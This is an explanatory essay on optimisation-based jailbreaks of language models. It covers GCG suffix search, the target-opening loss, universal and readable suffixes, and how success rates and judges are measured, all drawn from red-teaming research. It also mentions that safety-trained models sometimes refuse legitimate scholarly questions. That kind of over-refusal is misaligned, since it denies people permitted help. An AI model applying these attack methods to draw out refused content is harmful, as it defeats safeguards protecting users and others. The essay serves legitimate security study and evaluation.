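# Attacks on language models as loss minimisation: what the loss measures and how the approach compares with hand-written jailbreaks

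## Language models, refusals and jailbreaks

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies that offer such models as chatbots train them to decline certain requests, and a *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. Another approach treats the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker defines a number, the *loss*, for every candidate prompt, and a program searches for the prompt with the lowest loss. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method that later work uses as its baseline.

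### Token probabilities

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a non-technical guide for researchers. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

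The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_H,

p(y₁ … y_H | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_H | x, y₁ … y_{H−1}).

Each factor depends on the prompt and on all the answer tokens before it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the model gives the four tokens of "The capital is Paris" the (invented) probabilities 0.6, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98. The whole answer then has a probability of about 0.50. Longer answers are much less probable. For example, a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of roughly 0.00003. Any exact wording of a long answer is therefore improbable, even when its general meaning is almost certain, because many wordings share that meaning.

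A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a rule then has to choose one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, pictures a line of length 1 divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. *Sampling* means throwing a dart at the line at random and taking the token it hits. *Greedy decoding* takes the token with the longest piece every time. In Barolo's example, greedy decoding always continues with "participants", whereas sampling does so in only about 8 runs out of 100. A setting called temperature rescales the pieces before the throw. A low temperature lengthens the long pieces and shortens the short ones, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding, and a high temperature makes the lengths more even.

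Under greedy decoding, a model gives the same answer to the same prompt each time, so an attack prompt either works or fails. Under sampling, the prompt works with some probability, and a second try may turn out differently. Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer overall, because it looks only one token ahead. For example, it would choose a first token with probability 0.5 over one with probability 0.4. If the best continuations have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, the chosen pair has a probability of 0.15, while the other would have had 0.36.

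### What "aligned" means in this literature

A *base model* is a language model that has had only its first round of training, on large amounts of text. It treats an instruction as text to continue, and Barolo notes that it reproduces misinformation and abuse from its training data. Developers turn it into an assistant in two steps. They first train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They then have people rank alternative responses to the same prompt, train a separate model to predict those rankings, and adjust the language model to make responses with high predicted scores more probable.

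"Alignment" can refer to many efforts to bring AI systems into line with human values. Zou and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean making sure that a model does not generate harmful content, and they attribute this usage to language model researchers generally. In practice, a model aligned in this sense refuses requests for such content. Barolo points out that these models sometimes reject legitimate scholarly questions on sensitive subjects, so a refusal does not prove that the request was dangerous. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most jailbreak studies nevertheless treat safety and refusal as the same thing.

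Both training steps shift probability from some outputs to others. After a harmful request, the opening words of a refusal become very likely and those of a compliant answer very unlikely. The compliant answer keeps some probability, however small, because the formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token in the vocabulary a value above zero, as Aboulalaâ explains. An attacker who cannot retrain the model can still change these probabilities by changing the text it is given.

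### Hand-written and optimised jailbreaks

A person writes a jailbreak by hand by devising a scenario in ordinary language, such as a piece of fiction or a role for the model to play, in which the forbidden answer looks like the natural continuation. They try the prompt, read the reply and revise the prompt. Anyone can read the prompt and see roughly what it is meant to do.

An optimised jailbreak is produced by a program that leaves the request unchanged and adds a string of tokens, the *suffix*, after it. The program swaps tokens in the suffix and keeps the swaps that reduce the loss. The attack needs no invented scenario, and the finished suffix often reads as gibberish.

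The second approach comes from computer vision, where researchers had long known that very small changes to an image can completely change a classifier's output. The idea was hard to apply to text because a token, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another token. Zou and colleagues write that some earlier papers had reported failing to produce reliable attacks on language models by automatic search.

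Researchers who run these searches mostly want to find a model's weaknesses before somebody else does. This is usually called *red teaming*, which Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, define as proactively attacking a model to identify its vulnerabilities. They regard systematic jailbreaking as a prerequisite for safe deployment. Developers also use the results to check whether a new safeguard has helped, or which of two systems is more vulnerable. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. People with worse intentions can run the same search if they have a suitable model to run it on. Zou and colleagues mention "potentials for misuse", though they report laboratory demonstrations, not observed misuse.

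### White-box and black-box access

What an attacker can compute depends on his access to the model. With *white-box* access, he has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. He can use them to compute token probabilities and gradients, which estimate how small changes to each part of the input would affect the loss and so help him choose which changes to try. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone can get it for open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3 by downloading the weights.

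An attacker with *black-box* access sees only the model's outputs. The attacker cannot calculate a gradient directly, as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers, explains, and has to estimate one from many queries or search without one. How hard this is depends on what the outputs contain. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes systems that return a probability with each answer from those that return only the final decision. For language models, the equivalent distinction would be between a service that reports token probabilities with the text and one that returns only the text.

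GCG is a white-box attack, so when Robey (2024) compared several attacks in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, he could give direct results for GCG on only two models, Vicuna and Llama 2, both open-weight. To use GCG against a closed commercial model, an attacker has to find a suffix on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one, which the literature calls *transfer*.

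### Judges and success rates

A *judge* decides whether an attack has worked. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the judge as a function that takes the original request and the model's response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge may be a person, a simple program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model instructed to grade the response. Automatic judges do not always agree with human readers, and the choice of judge can change the results.

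The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the average of these verdicts over a set of test requests. With n requests P₁ to P_n and a response R_i to the attacked version of each,

ASR = (1/n) × [J(R₁, P₁) + … + J(R_n, P_n)],

where J is the judge. An ASR of 0.4 means that the attack obtained an answer judged harmful for 40% of the requests.

An attack's success rate is the share of requests on which it succeeds, not the share of attempts, and the number of attempts per request can differ greatly between studies. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which Huang and colleagues compared their own method with GCG on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. GCG had a success rate of 0.31, and Huang and colleagues' method had 0.89. The GCG figure came from a single response per request. For their own method, Huang and colleagues drew 392 responses per request under varying decoding settings,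 and a scoring model selected the most promising one for the judge. This is close to testing whether at least one of 392 responses succeeds. A request with only a 1% chance of success on each independent try would pass that test 98% of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. The two figures therefore do not show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also ran a test without any jailbreak. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 160 plain requests from an earlier benchmark, fifty times each at a high temperature, and counted a request as successful if any of the fifty responses passed the judge. The success rate was 0.83. This is partly because the benchmark includes questions that hardly anyone would call harmful, such as one about adult dating apps. But repetition also raises the rate, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many times each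 request was tried.

### Why a yes-or-no verdict gives a search little direction

For a single response to a single request, the judge's verdict is either 0 or 1. This is adequate for scoring an existing attack but gives little guidance for finding one. Suppose the model refuses the request with each of two candidate suffixes, but the first leaves the probability of a compliant answer at one in a million while the second raises it to one in a hundred. The judge returns 0 for both, so a program that uses only the verdicts cannot tell that the second is better. Testing every suffix is infeasible, because even ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁷ combinations. Sampling many responses to each candidate would in principle reveal the difference, but at odds of one in a million, the first success takes about a million responses on average.

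Cheng and colleagues describe the same difficulty for image classifiers. If an attacker sees only the final decision, the loss is a step function, flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps, so there is no slope to follow. They instead measured how far one has to move from the original image in a given direction before the decision changes. This distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, so a search can reduce it gradually. Text has no obvious equivalent, because tokens are discrete.

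Training a model by trial and error, even on harmless tasks, is difficult when feedback is pass-or-fail and the model rarely succeeds. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a pass-or-fail score rewarded only 21 of 6,000 answers. The rest scored zero, including some that had met around 90% of the grading criteria, and the model learned nothing from batches in which every answer scored zero. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that yes-or-no feedback was good enough for mazes, which the model could already solve fairly often, but of little use for harder puzzles, where it started with almost no successes. Attacking a well-defended model is like the harder puzzles, because almost every early attempt fails.

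Mohammedalamen and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether a graded score helps in an actual attack. They trained a program by trial and error to reword prompts, using either a yes-or-no signal or a graded one that measured how closely the model's answer resembled a reference answer. On two small Llama models, the graded signal did slightly better (36.8% against 32.4%, and 35.2% against 31.4%), with overlapping error ranges. It did clearly worse on two other small models, Qwen3-4B (46.4% against 63.1%) and Tiny-aya (49.4% against 59.2%). When the researchers added safety filters around the models, the graded signal did better in every combination. They suspect that the yes-or-no signal fails where refusals are frequent and successes rare, and that a graded signal can hinder the search on easier targets if it is a poor measure of success.

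Their explanation is a hypothesis drawn from four small models, but it identifies the two properties an attacker needs in a loss. The loss must change before the attack first succeeds, and its changes must track success. A language model's token probabilities meet the first requirement, because swapping a single token can raise them slightly while the model still visibly refuses. Experiments must determine whether they also meet the second.

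## How an attack is written as a loss

### The ideal loss

An attacker who wants an answer to a forbidden request does not usually care how the model words it. The most faithful loss would therefore take every harmful answer into account. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, define such a loss before they propose a more practical one. Let Y be the set of all answers that a judge would count as harmful. For an attack prompt x, the ideal loss is

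L_ideal(x) = −log [sum of p(y | x) over all answers y in Y].

The sum in brackets is the probability that an answer sampled from the model is harmful. The logarithm spreads out very small probabilities, and the minus sign means that a lower loss is better for the attacker. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a million gives 13.8.

Nobody can compute this sum in practice. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of a hundred tokens, and the judge would have to decide whether each one belongs in Y. Sampling could estimate the sum, but too slowly for a search. Zhu and colleagues also consider predicting the rest of an answer from the model's internal state, but they write that current techniques predict only a few tokens ahead, while recognising a harmful answer can take hundreds.

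Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe the same obstacle for attacks that use gradients. They wanted to make chatbots produce toxic language. To check one prompt, they would have had to run the model once for every token of its answer, then trace the gradient back through all of those runs. They instead minimised a *surrogate*, a quantity used in place of the real goal because it is easier to compute.

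### The target-opening loss

The usual surrogate depends only on how the answer begins. The attacker chooses the first words of a compliant answer, the *target opening*, and searches for a prompt that makes the model likely to start with exactly those words. Zou and colleagues use "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, for example "Sure, here is a bread recipe".

Let x be everything the model reads before it answers. This includes the developer's instructions, the markers that separate the speakers' turns, the request and the suffix. Let t₁ to t_H be the tokens of the target opening. As with any answer, the probability of the opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the loss is a sum with one term per token:

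L(x) = −log p(t₁ … t_H | x) = −log p(t₁ | x) − log p(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − log p(t_H | x, t₁ … t_{H−1}).

Each term in the loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the corresponding token, and grows without limit as that token's probability approaches zero. Within x, the search can change only the suffix. In a chatbot, the attacker does not control the last tokens before the answer, because the software inserts a marker there to open the model's turn.

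To calculate the loss, a program places the target opening after the prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the opening. This takes one run of the model, without generating any text. The model computes each probability as if it had already written the earlier tokens of the opening, a procedure known as *teacher forcing*. A model that would almost never begin an answer with "Sure" can therefore still give a high probability to the comma after it.

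Zhu and colleagues show how this quantity relates to the ideal loss. The probability of an opening equals the combined probability of all the complete answers that begin with it, whatever comes afterwards. The attacker therefore does not have to choose a complete answer in advance. If A stands for "the answer is harmful" and B for "the answer begins with the target opening", the laws of probability give

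p(A) = p(B) × p(A | B) + p(not B) × p(A | not B).

The ideal loss is −log p(A), where A is the event that the model gives a useful harmful answer. The target-opening loss is −log p(B), where B is the event that the response begins with the target opening. Lowering the target-opening loss is a good way to lower the ideal loss if p(A | B) is high, which means that a model that has begun to comply normally carries on. This works poorly if the model often begins with the opening and then gives a useless answer. The target-opening loss also ignores harmful answers that begin differently.

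Both early papers assumed that p(A | B) was high, and both offered some support. Carlini and colleagues report that a model that starts with harmful text continues producing it without further help from the attacker. Zou and colleagues write that the opening seems to switch the model into a "mode" in which the forbidden content follows. But Carlini and colleagues also found a few exceptions when they read some of the answers. In one, the chatbot Vicuna produced the insult the attack targeted and then wrote that it was only joking. Their automatic check counted this as a success because it looked only for the toxic word. The check was therefore better suited to showing that an attack could force a word than to showing what the model would write afterwards.

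### Why the target is an opening

Zou and colleagues give two reasons for not using a complete answer as the target, although the same formula would allow it. A complete answer fixes one wording, although many others would serve the attacker equally well and the model may be far more likely to produce some of them. It also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that would work on many. They do use whole strings as targets in a separate test, but that test measures how precisely an attack can control the output, so the exact wording matters.

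The opposite extreme is to target only the first token. According to Zou and colleagues, this was often enough in earlier attacks that used images, where the attacker can alter the input more freely. In text, a suffix could achieve a low loss without making the model comply. For example, it could tell the model to ignore the request and tell a joke, and the model might begin with "Sure" before telling it. A target that restates the request, such as "Sure, here is a bread recipe", prevents most of these failures because a reply that tells a joke is unlikely to begin that way.

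A longer opening therefore ties the model more closely to the request, but it also gives the search more tokens to make likely. Zhu and colleagues found that once the model has produced an opening, longer ones tend to lead to harmful answers more often. They also found that the search tends to start at a higher loss when the opening is longer.

The idea of targeting an affirmative opening came from people who wrote jailbreaks by hand, some of whom told the model to begin its answer with "sure". Zou and colleagues describe this as only marginally successful, and say that slightly better safety training often defeats it. In an optimised attack, the suffix can be any string of tokens that makes the opening more probable, even if it doesn't ask for that opening.

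### A worked example

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for bread recipes, and an attacker chooses the target opening "Here is a bread recipe", which has five tokens. The table gives invented probabilities for these tokens under two candidate suffixes. Only the first token's probability differs between them.

| Target token | Probability with suffix A | −log | Probability with suffix B | −log |
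|---|---|---|---|---|
| Here | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| a | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| bread | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| recipe | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Whole opening | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.0007 | 7.30 |

With suffix A, the loss is about 0.50 (0.10 per token), and a model that samples its answers would begin with the target opening about 61% of the time. With suffix B, the loss is 7.3, and the model would do so less than once in a thousand tries.

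The word "Here" accounts for 95% of suffix B's loss. Doubling its probability from 0.001 to 0.002 would lower the loss by 0.69, whereas making the other four tokens certain would lower it by only 0.39. The loss depends on the logarithm of each probability, so doubling a tiny probability lowers it by as much as doubling a large one.

A very improbable token at any position would dominate the sum in the same way. With a safety-trained model, it is usually the first token, because refusals and compliant answers tend to differ from the first word. Teacher forcing makes many of the later tokens easier to predict, because the model is given the target tokens that precede them. For example, "bread" is easy to predict after a request for a bread recipe and the words "Here is a". Zhu and colleagues cite work by Liao and Sun in which attacks failed to produce the opening because the loss on the first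 token stayed high.

### Sums, averages and weights

Carlini and colleagues add up the terms for all the target tokens. Dividing this total by the number of tokens gives an average. For a single fixed opening, the same suffix minimises both, so the choice makes no difference to the search. It matters when comparing openings of different lengths. An average of 0.10 per token corresponds to a probability of 61% for a five-token opening, but only about 14% for a twenty-token one. A published loss of 0.10 is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader also knows the length of the target and whether the figure is a total or an average.

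Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, give the early tokens more weight because they strongly influence everything the model writes afterwards. They multiply the first term by 1, the second by 1/2, the third by 1/3 and so on. In the example, this nearly halves the loss for suffix A, from 0.50 to 0.26, but barely changes it for suffix B, from 7.30 to 7.06.

The weights have a larger effect on long openings. Suppose an opening has twenty tokens, and each of the last nineteen has a probability of 0.9. Without weights, these nineteen add 2.0 to the loss, as much as a first token with a probability of 0.14. With weights they add only 0.27, which steers the search towards improving the beginning. However, an unweighted loss can be converted into the probability of the opening (a loss of 0.50 always means 61%), and a weighted loss can't, because openings with many different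 probabilities can have the same weighted loss, such as 0.26.

### One suffix for several requests or models

If a suffix works on only one request, an attacker has to find a new one for the next. To find a *universal* suffix, Zou and colleagues take a set of requests, give each its own target opening, and add up the losses. Paulus and colleagues formulate the problem with the same sum.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total loss is low only if the suffix does reasonably well on every request. Suppose one suffix gives the target openings of two requests probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, and another gives both a probability of 0.1. The first has a total loss of 7.0 and the second 4.6, so the second ranks higher, even though the first would nearly always produce the target opening for one request and the second would usually fail on both.

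The ideal loss differs because it adds the probabilities of the harmful answers before taking the logarithm, so a prompt scores well if any one of those answers is likely. Zhu and colleagues point out this difference, and their method uses the same form for a small set of alternative openings to the same request.

Zou and colleagues found that adding requests one at a time worked better than including them all from the start. Their program begins with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all those already included. Because the loss is a total over the included requests, it can jump when a new one is added, even though the suffix has not become any worse.

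They also add up the losses that several models assign to the opening, hoping that a suffix that works on all of them will work on others too. The gradients are easy to combine only if the models share a vocabulary, because otherwise the gradients refer to different lists of replacement tokens.

### A penalty for unreadable text

A filter can detect a gibberish suffix by measuring how improbable the text is. Paulus and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss:

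total loss = target-opening loss + λ × readability penalty.

A separate language model, not otherwise used in the attack, estimates how probable the suffix is as an ordinary continuation of the request. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the weight λ sets how much readability counts in the loss.

Suppose a gibberish suffix has a target-opening loss of 0.5 and a penalty of 92, while a readable one has a loss of 2.0 and a penalty of 23. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 1.42 and 2.23, so the search prefers the gibberish suffix. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 9.7 and 4.3, so it prefers the readable one, even though that suffix makes the target opening less likely. A fall in the total can mean that the model has become more likely to comply or only that the suffix reads better. Comparing such a search with an ordinary one therefore requires the target-opening loss on its own.

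Paulus and colleagues use this loss to train another language model to write suffixes. They don't need gradients from the model under attack, only the probabilities it gives to the target tokens. Researchers can change the loss and the search method independently. For example, in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) keep the formula but change the text of the opening and parts of the search.

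### Where the formulation comes from

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), a paper on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. As with a jailbreak, this condition is either met or not. The paper replaces it with a loss and minimises a sum of two terms, the size of the change and the classifier's loss on the chosen label. A constant sets the balance between them, as λ does in *AdvPrompter*, and the search tries several values of it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) names cross-entropy as a common choice for the second term. For a single label, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the label's probability. The target-opening loss is the same quantity for a sequence of tokens.

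Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients on text, which cannot change gradually as an image can. They represented each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's position in the alphabet. The gradient treats these entries as if they could take any value, so it estimates how the loss would change if the 1 moved elsewhere. One forward and one backward pass through the classifier produce estimates for every possible replacement, while testing the replacements individually would take a separate run for each. In one case, changing a single letter in a news item about Soweto changed the classifier's label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. *HotFlip* raises the loss on the correct label, and any wrong label will do, whereas a jailbreak search lowers the loss on a particular target.

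In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for a single sequence of tokens that would mislead a model when added to any input. This was a forerunner of the universal suffix. On one category of a test in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another, such a sequence reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. *AutoPrompt* (2020) used automatic search to find out what language models know rather than to attack them. It looks for prompt tokens that make the correct label likely and keeps the best ones for the next round.

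Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, brought the method close to its present form. They wanted to find unexpected behaviour before a model's release, such as a French prompt that the model continues in English. Their search method, ARCA, looks for a prompt and an output together, where the model must produce that output under greedy decoding. This requirement has no useful gradient, because picking the most probable token is another all-or-nothing step, so they replaced it with a reward for a high log-probability of the output. If the output is fixed in advance, for example as a particular senator's name, the task is to maximise log p(output | prompt), which is the target-opening loss with its sign reversed.

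The formula alone was not enough to produce jailbreaks reliably. Carlini and colleagues tested ARCA and another method, GBDA, on chat models. The attacker controlled up to thirty tokens and tried to make the model produce a toxic target of one to three tokens. Against Vicuna, which had some safety training, ARCA succeeded in 8% of cases at best and GBDA in 1%. Either the model was robust or the searches were too weak to find the prompts that would break it.

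To find out which, they built harmless problems that they knew had solutions. They put large numbers of token sequences in front of passages from Wikipedia and recorded what GPT-2, an older model, wrote next. As targets, they chose outputs with a probability of about one in a million. At least one sequence was known to produce each target, and the attacks had to find it or another that did the same. ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The attacks' failures against Vicuna were therefore not evidence that its safety training could withstand attack.

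Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept pictures, using the target-opening loss but changing pixels instead of tokens. They succeeded every time on every model they tried. This suggested that the difficulty with text was the search through tokens, not the loss, and they conjectured that a better search would succeed. It did not prove that text attacks were possible, because a picture gives an attacker much more freedom than thirty tokens do.

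GCG, which Carlini and Nasr also worked on, confirmed the conjecture later the same year. It keeps the target-opening loss, with an opening that restates the request, and its search differs from *AutoPrompt*'s mainly in considering replacements at every position of the suffix at once. The ingredients had been available for some time, and Zou and colleagues suspect that nobody had managed this before because earlier work on text focused on classifiers, where an attack counts only if the altered text still means the same to a human reader. When Ebrahimi and colleagues imposed rules of this kind on changes to whole words in film reviews, they could produce only 41 examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. A jailbreak search has no such restriction. A safety-trained model should refuse a harmful request whatever text follows it, so even a nonsense suffix counts as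 a success if the model complies.

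## What a given value of the loss tells you

### From loss to probability

The target-opening loss L is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the probability is

P(opening) = exp(−L),

where exp(−L) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −L. L is the total over all the tokens of the opening, using natural logarithms. A reader who has only the average per token must first multiply it by the number of tokens.

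| Total loss | P(opening) | Average number of samples until the opening appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1.6 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 9.2 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, use the same calculation to estimate how often a model will reproduce a passage from its training data. They checked it on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each. The chance of seeing a passage at least once agreed with the value computed from the token probabilities. They also give the number of samples n needed for a chance c of at least one success as n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − P). At a loss of 1.6, eleven samples give a 90% chance of seeing the opening at least once.

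Percentage changes in the loss are misleading. A fall from 13.8 to 6.9 halves the loss, but the model still produces the opening only once in a thousand tries. A fall from 2.3 to 0.1 is smaller in absolute terms but raises the probability from 10% to 90%.

The conversion assumes that the program samples from the model's unadjusted probabilities, but many services adjust them. Besides changing the temperature, a service may use *top-k sampling*, which discards all but the k most probable tokens at each step. If any token of the opening falls outside the top k, the opening can't appear. A loss of 5 may therefore mean a 0.7% chance or no chance, depending on the service.

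There is also a small error in the other direction. A model can usually write the same text with different tokens, for instance "bread" as one token or as two fragments, but the loss counts only one version, so the probability of the text is slightly higher than exp(−L). Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated that the difference changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though by more in text with long, complex words. On a loss of 10, half a percent is 0.05, too little to matter here.

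### When greedy decoding must produce the opening

If the total loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, greedy decoding is certain to produce the target opening. A loss below ln 2 means that the probabilities of the target tokens multiply to more than one half. Since no probability exceeds 1, each must be at least as large as the product. Every target token therefore has a probability above one half, which makes it the most likely token at its step. Greedy decoding picks the first target token, so the text before the second token is the same as the text used to compute the loss. It then picks the second token for the same reason, and so on to the end of the opening.

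The threshold can't be any higher. Suppose the first target token has a probability of 0.49, a refusal word has 0.51, and the other target tokens are certain to follow. The loss is then 0.71, and greedy decoding picks the refusal word.

Greedy decoding can also produce an opening whose loss is above 0.69, because a token can be the most probable one without having a probability above one half. Suppose each of an opening's 16 tokens has a probability of 0.4 and no alternative exceeds 0.3. The loss is 14.7 and sampling would produce the opening less than once in two million tries, but greedy decoding produces it every time. Greedy decoding cannot produce the opening if the loss exceeds H × ln V, where H is the number of tokens in the opening and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The most probable token always has a probability of at least 1/V, and a loss that high means at least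 one target token falls below 1/V. For 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is 173. Between 0.69 and 173, the loss alone does not determine whether greedy decoding will produce the opening.

Two invented openings of 16 tokens show the difference. Both have an average loss of 0.1, for a total of 1.6, but in one the loss is spread evenly over the tokens and in the other it is concentrated in a single token. The table's sampling figure at a temperature of 0.5 is based on the assumption that one other token holds all the remaining probability at each step.

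| | Even opening | Uneven opening |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 16 tokens at 0.905 | one at 0.20, 15 at 1 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 84% | 6% |
| Greedy decoding | always | probably never |

Greedy decoding would choose the token with a probability of 0.20 only if no other token had a higher probability, so the remaining 0.80 would have to be spread over at least four tokens. That can happen in ordinary prose, but after a forbidden request most of the 0.80 is likely to go to one or two words that begin a refusal. The first-token failures that *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) reported were of this kind, since the overall loss was low.

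Hayes and colleagues give a real example that involves no attack. They asked Pythia 12B to continue a passage from its training data, with the next 50 tokens as the target. The model ranked the correct token first at 49 of the 50 positions and second at the other. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never returned to the passage. Top-k sampling had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50 tokens, which corresponds to a total loss of 1.8, or 0.04 per token. Greedy decoding can therefore fail even when the average loss is very low, and the average at which it can fail gets lower as the target gets longer. For a 16-token opening, the guarantee requires an average below 0.043.

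Checking whether each target token ranks first is a better way to predict the result of greedy decoding than looking at the loss value. The program already has this information when it computes the loss.

### From the opening to harm

As the previous section showed, the probability of a harmful answer, P(harm), depends on P(opening), on how often harm follows the opening, and on how often it follows some other beginning. The prompt affects all three, but the loss measures only P(opening). A prompt with a lower loss can therefore be less likely to produce a harmful answer than one with a higher loss, as the following invented numbers show.

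| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| P(opening) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Target-opening loss | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| P(harm given opening) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| P(harm given no opening) | 0 | 0.05 |
| P(harm) | 0.09 | 0.245 |
| Ideal loss, −log P(harm) | 2.41 | 1.41 |

With prompt A, the model begins with the target words 90% of the time, but only 10% of those responses go on to give a harmful answer. With prompt B, it begins with the target words only 30% of the time, but 70% of those responses go on to give a harmful answer, as do 5% of the responses that open differently. The search selects A because it has the lower loss, although B is almost three times as likely to produce a harmful answer (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.245, against 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09).

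Without information about the continuation, the loss places no limits on P(harm). If P(opening) is 0.9, P(harm) can still be anything from 0 to 1. The loss does rank prompts correctly in one simple case. Suppose the chance of harm is q after the opening and r without it, and that these two numbers are the same for every prompt. Then

P(harm) = r + (q − r) × P(opening),

which rises with P(opening) as long as q is larger than r. The case for the target-opening loss rests on something close to this assumption. It fails when some suffixes produce the opening in a way that makes a useful answer less likely, as a suffix that asks for a joke would.

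Zhu and colleagues estimate q separately by writing the opening into the model's answer themselves, letting the model finish it 25 times, and counting how many of the results a judge considers harmful. They use the estimate to choose openings before the search starts. The optimised suffix does not exist yet, so they substitute a simple hand-written prompt. The estimate still correlated with the eventual success rate.

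Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, also approximate P(harm), but without choosing an opening. They build a tree of likely answers, keeping only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a fixed number or until these account for a set share of the probability. A judge labels the answers at the ends of the branches, and the researchers add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. They count the discarded branches as unknown, so if the judge is right, the total is a lower bound on P(harm). The bound can be loose, because a tree that keeps 95% of the probability at every step may retain only 36% of it after twenty steps.

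Kapoor and colleagues applied this to four open-weight models and 100 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, none gave a harmful answer to a plain request. The estimated probability of harm was 0.4% for two Qwen models but 21.1% for a Mistral model. Models that refuse under greedy decoding can therefore have very different values of P(harm), as well as of P(opening).

### Consistent losses

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss *consistent* if a better value always means a stronger attack. (Their attacker maximises the loss, so a better value is a higher one.) They distinguish inconsistency from the more familiar problem of a loss that is hard to optimise. If a loss is inconsistent, even a search guaranteed to find its best possible value may return an attack that fails. The target-opening loss is not consistent in this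 sense, as the example of prompts A and B shows.

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, mostly for image classifiers, and circumvented all of them. One of the defences adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the classifier's scores shift in an unusual way. The standard attack makes the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong label. The resulting confidence is far higher than for ordinary images, which is one of the things the defence detects, so the lower the attack's loss, the easier it was to detect. The researchers instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The defence's developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but it caught only 17% of these images in one version and 10% in another. After a further change to account for the noise, it caught none.

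In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) apply the term to jailbreaks, calling the target-opening loss inconsistent. In their example, a suffix gave the opening a probability above 60% on the model Gemma 1.1, but the model completed the answer harmlessly. A probability of 60% corresponds to a loss of 0.51, which is below ln 2, so greedy decoding was certain to produce the opening, and the attack failed only because of the text that followed.

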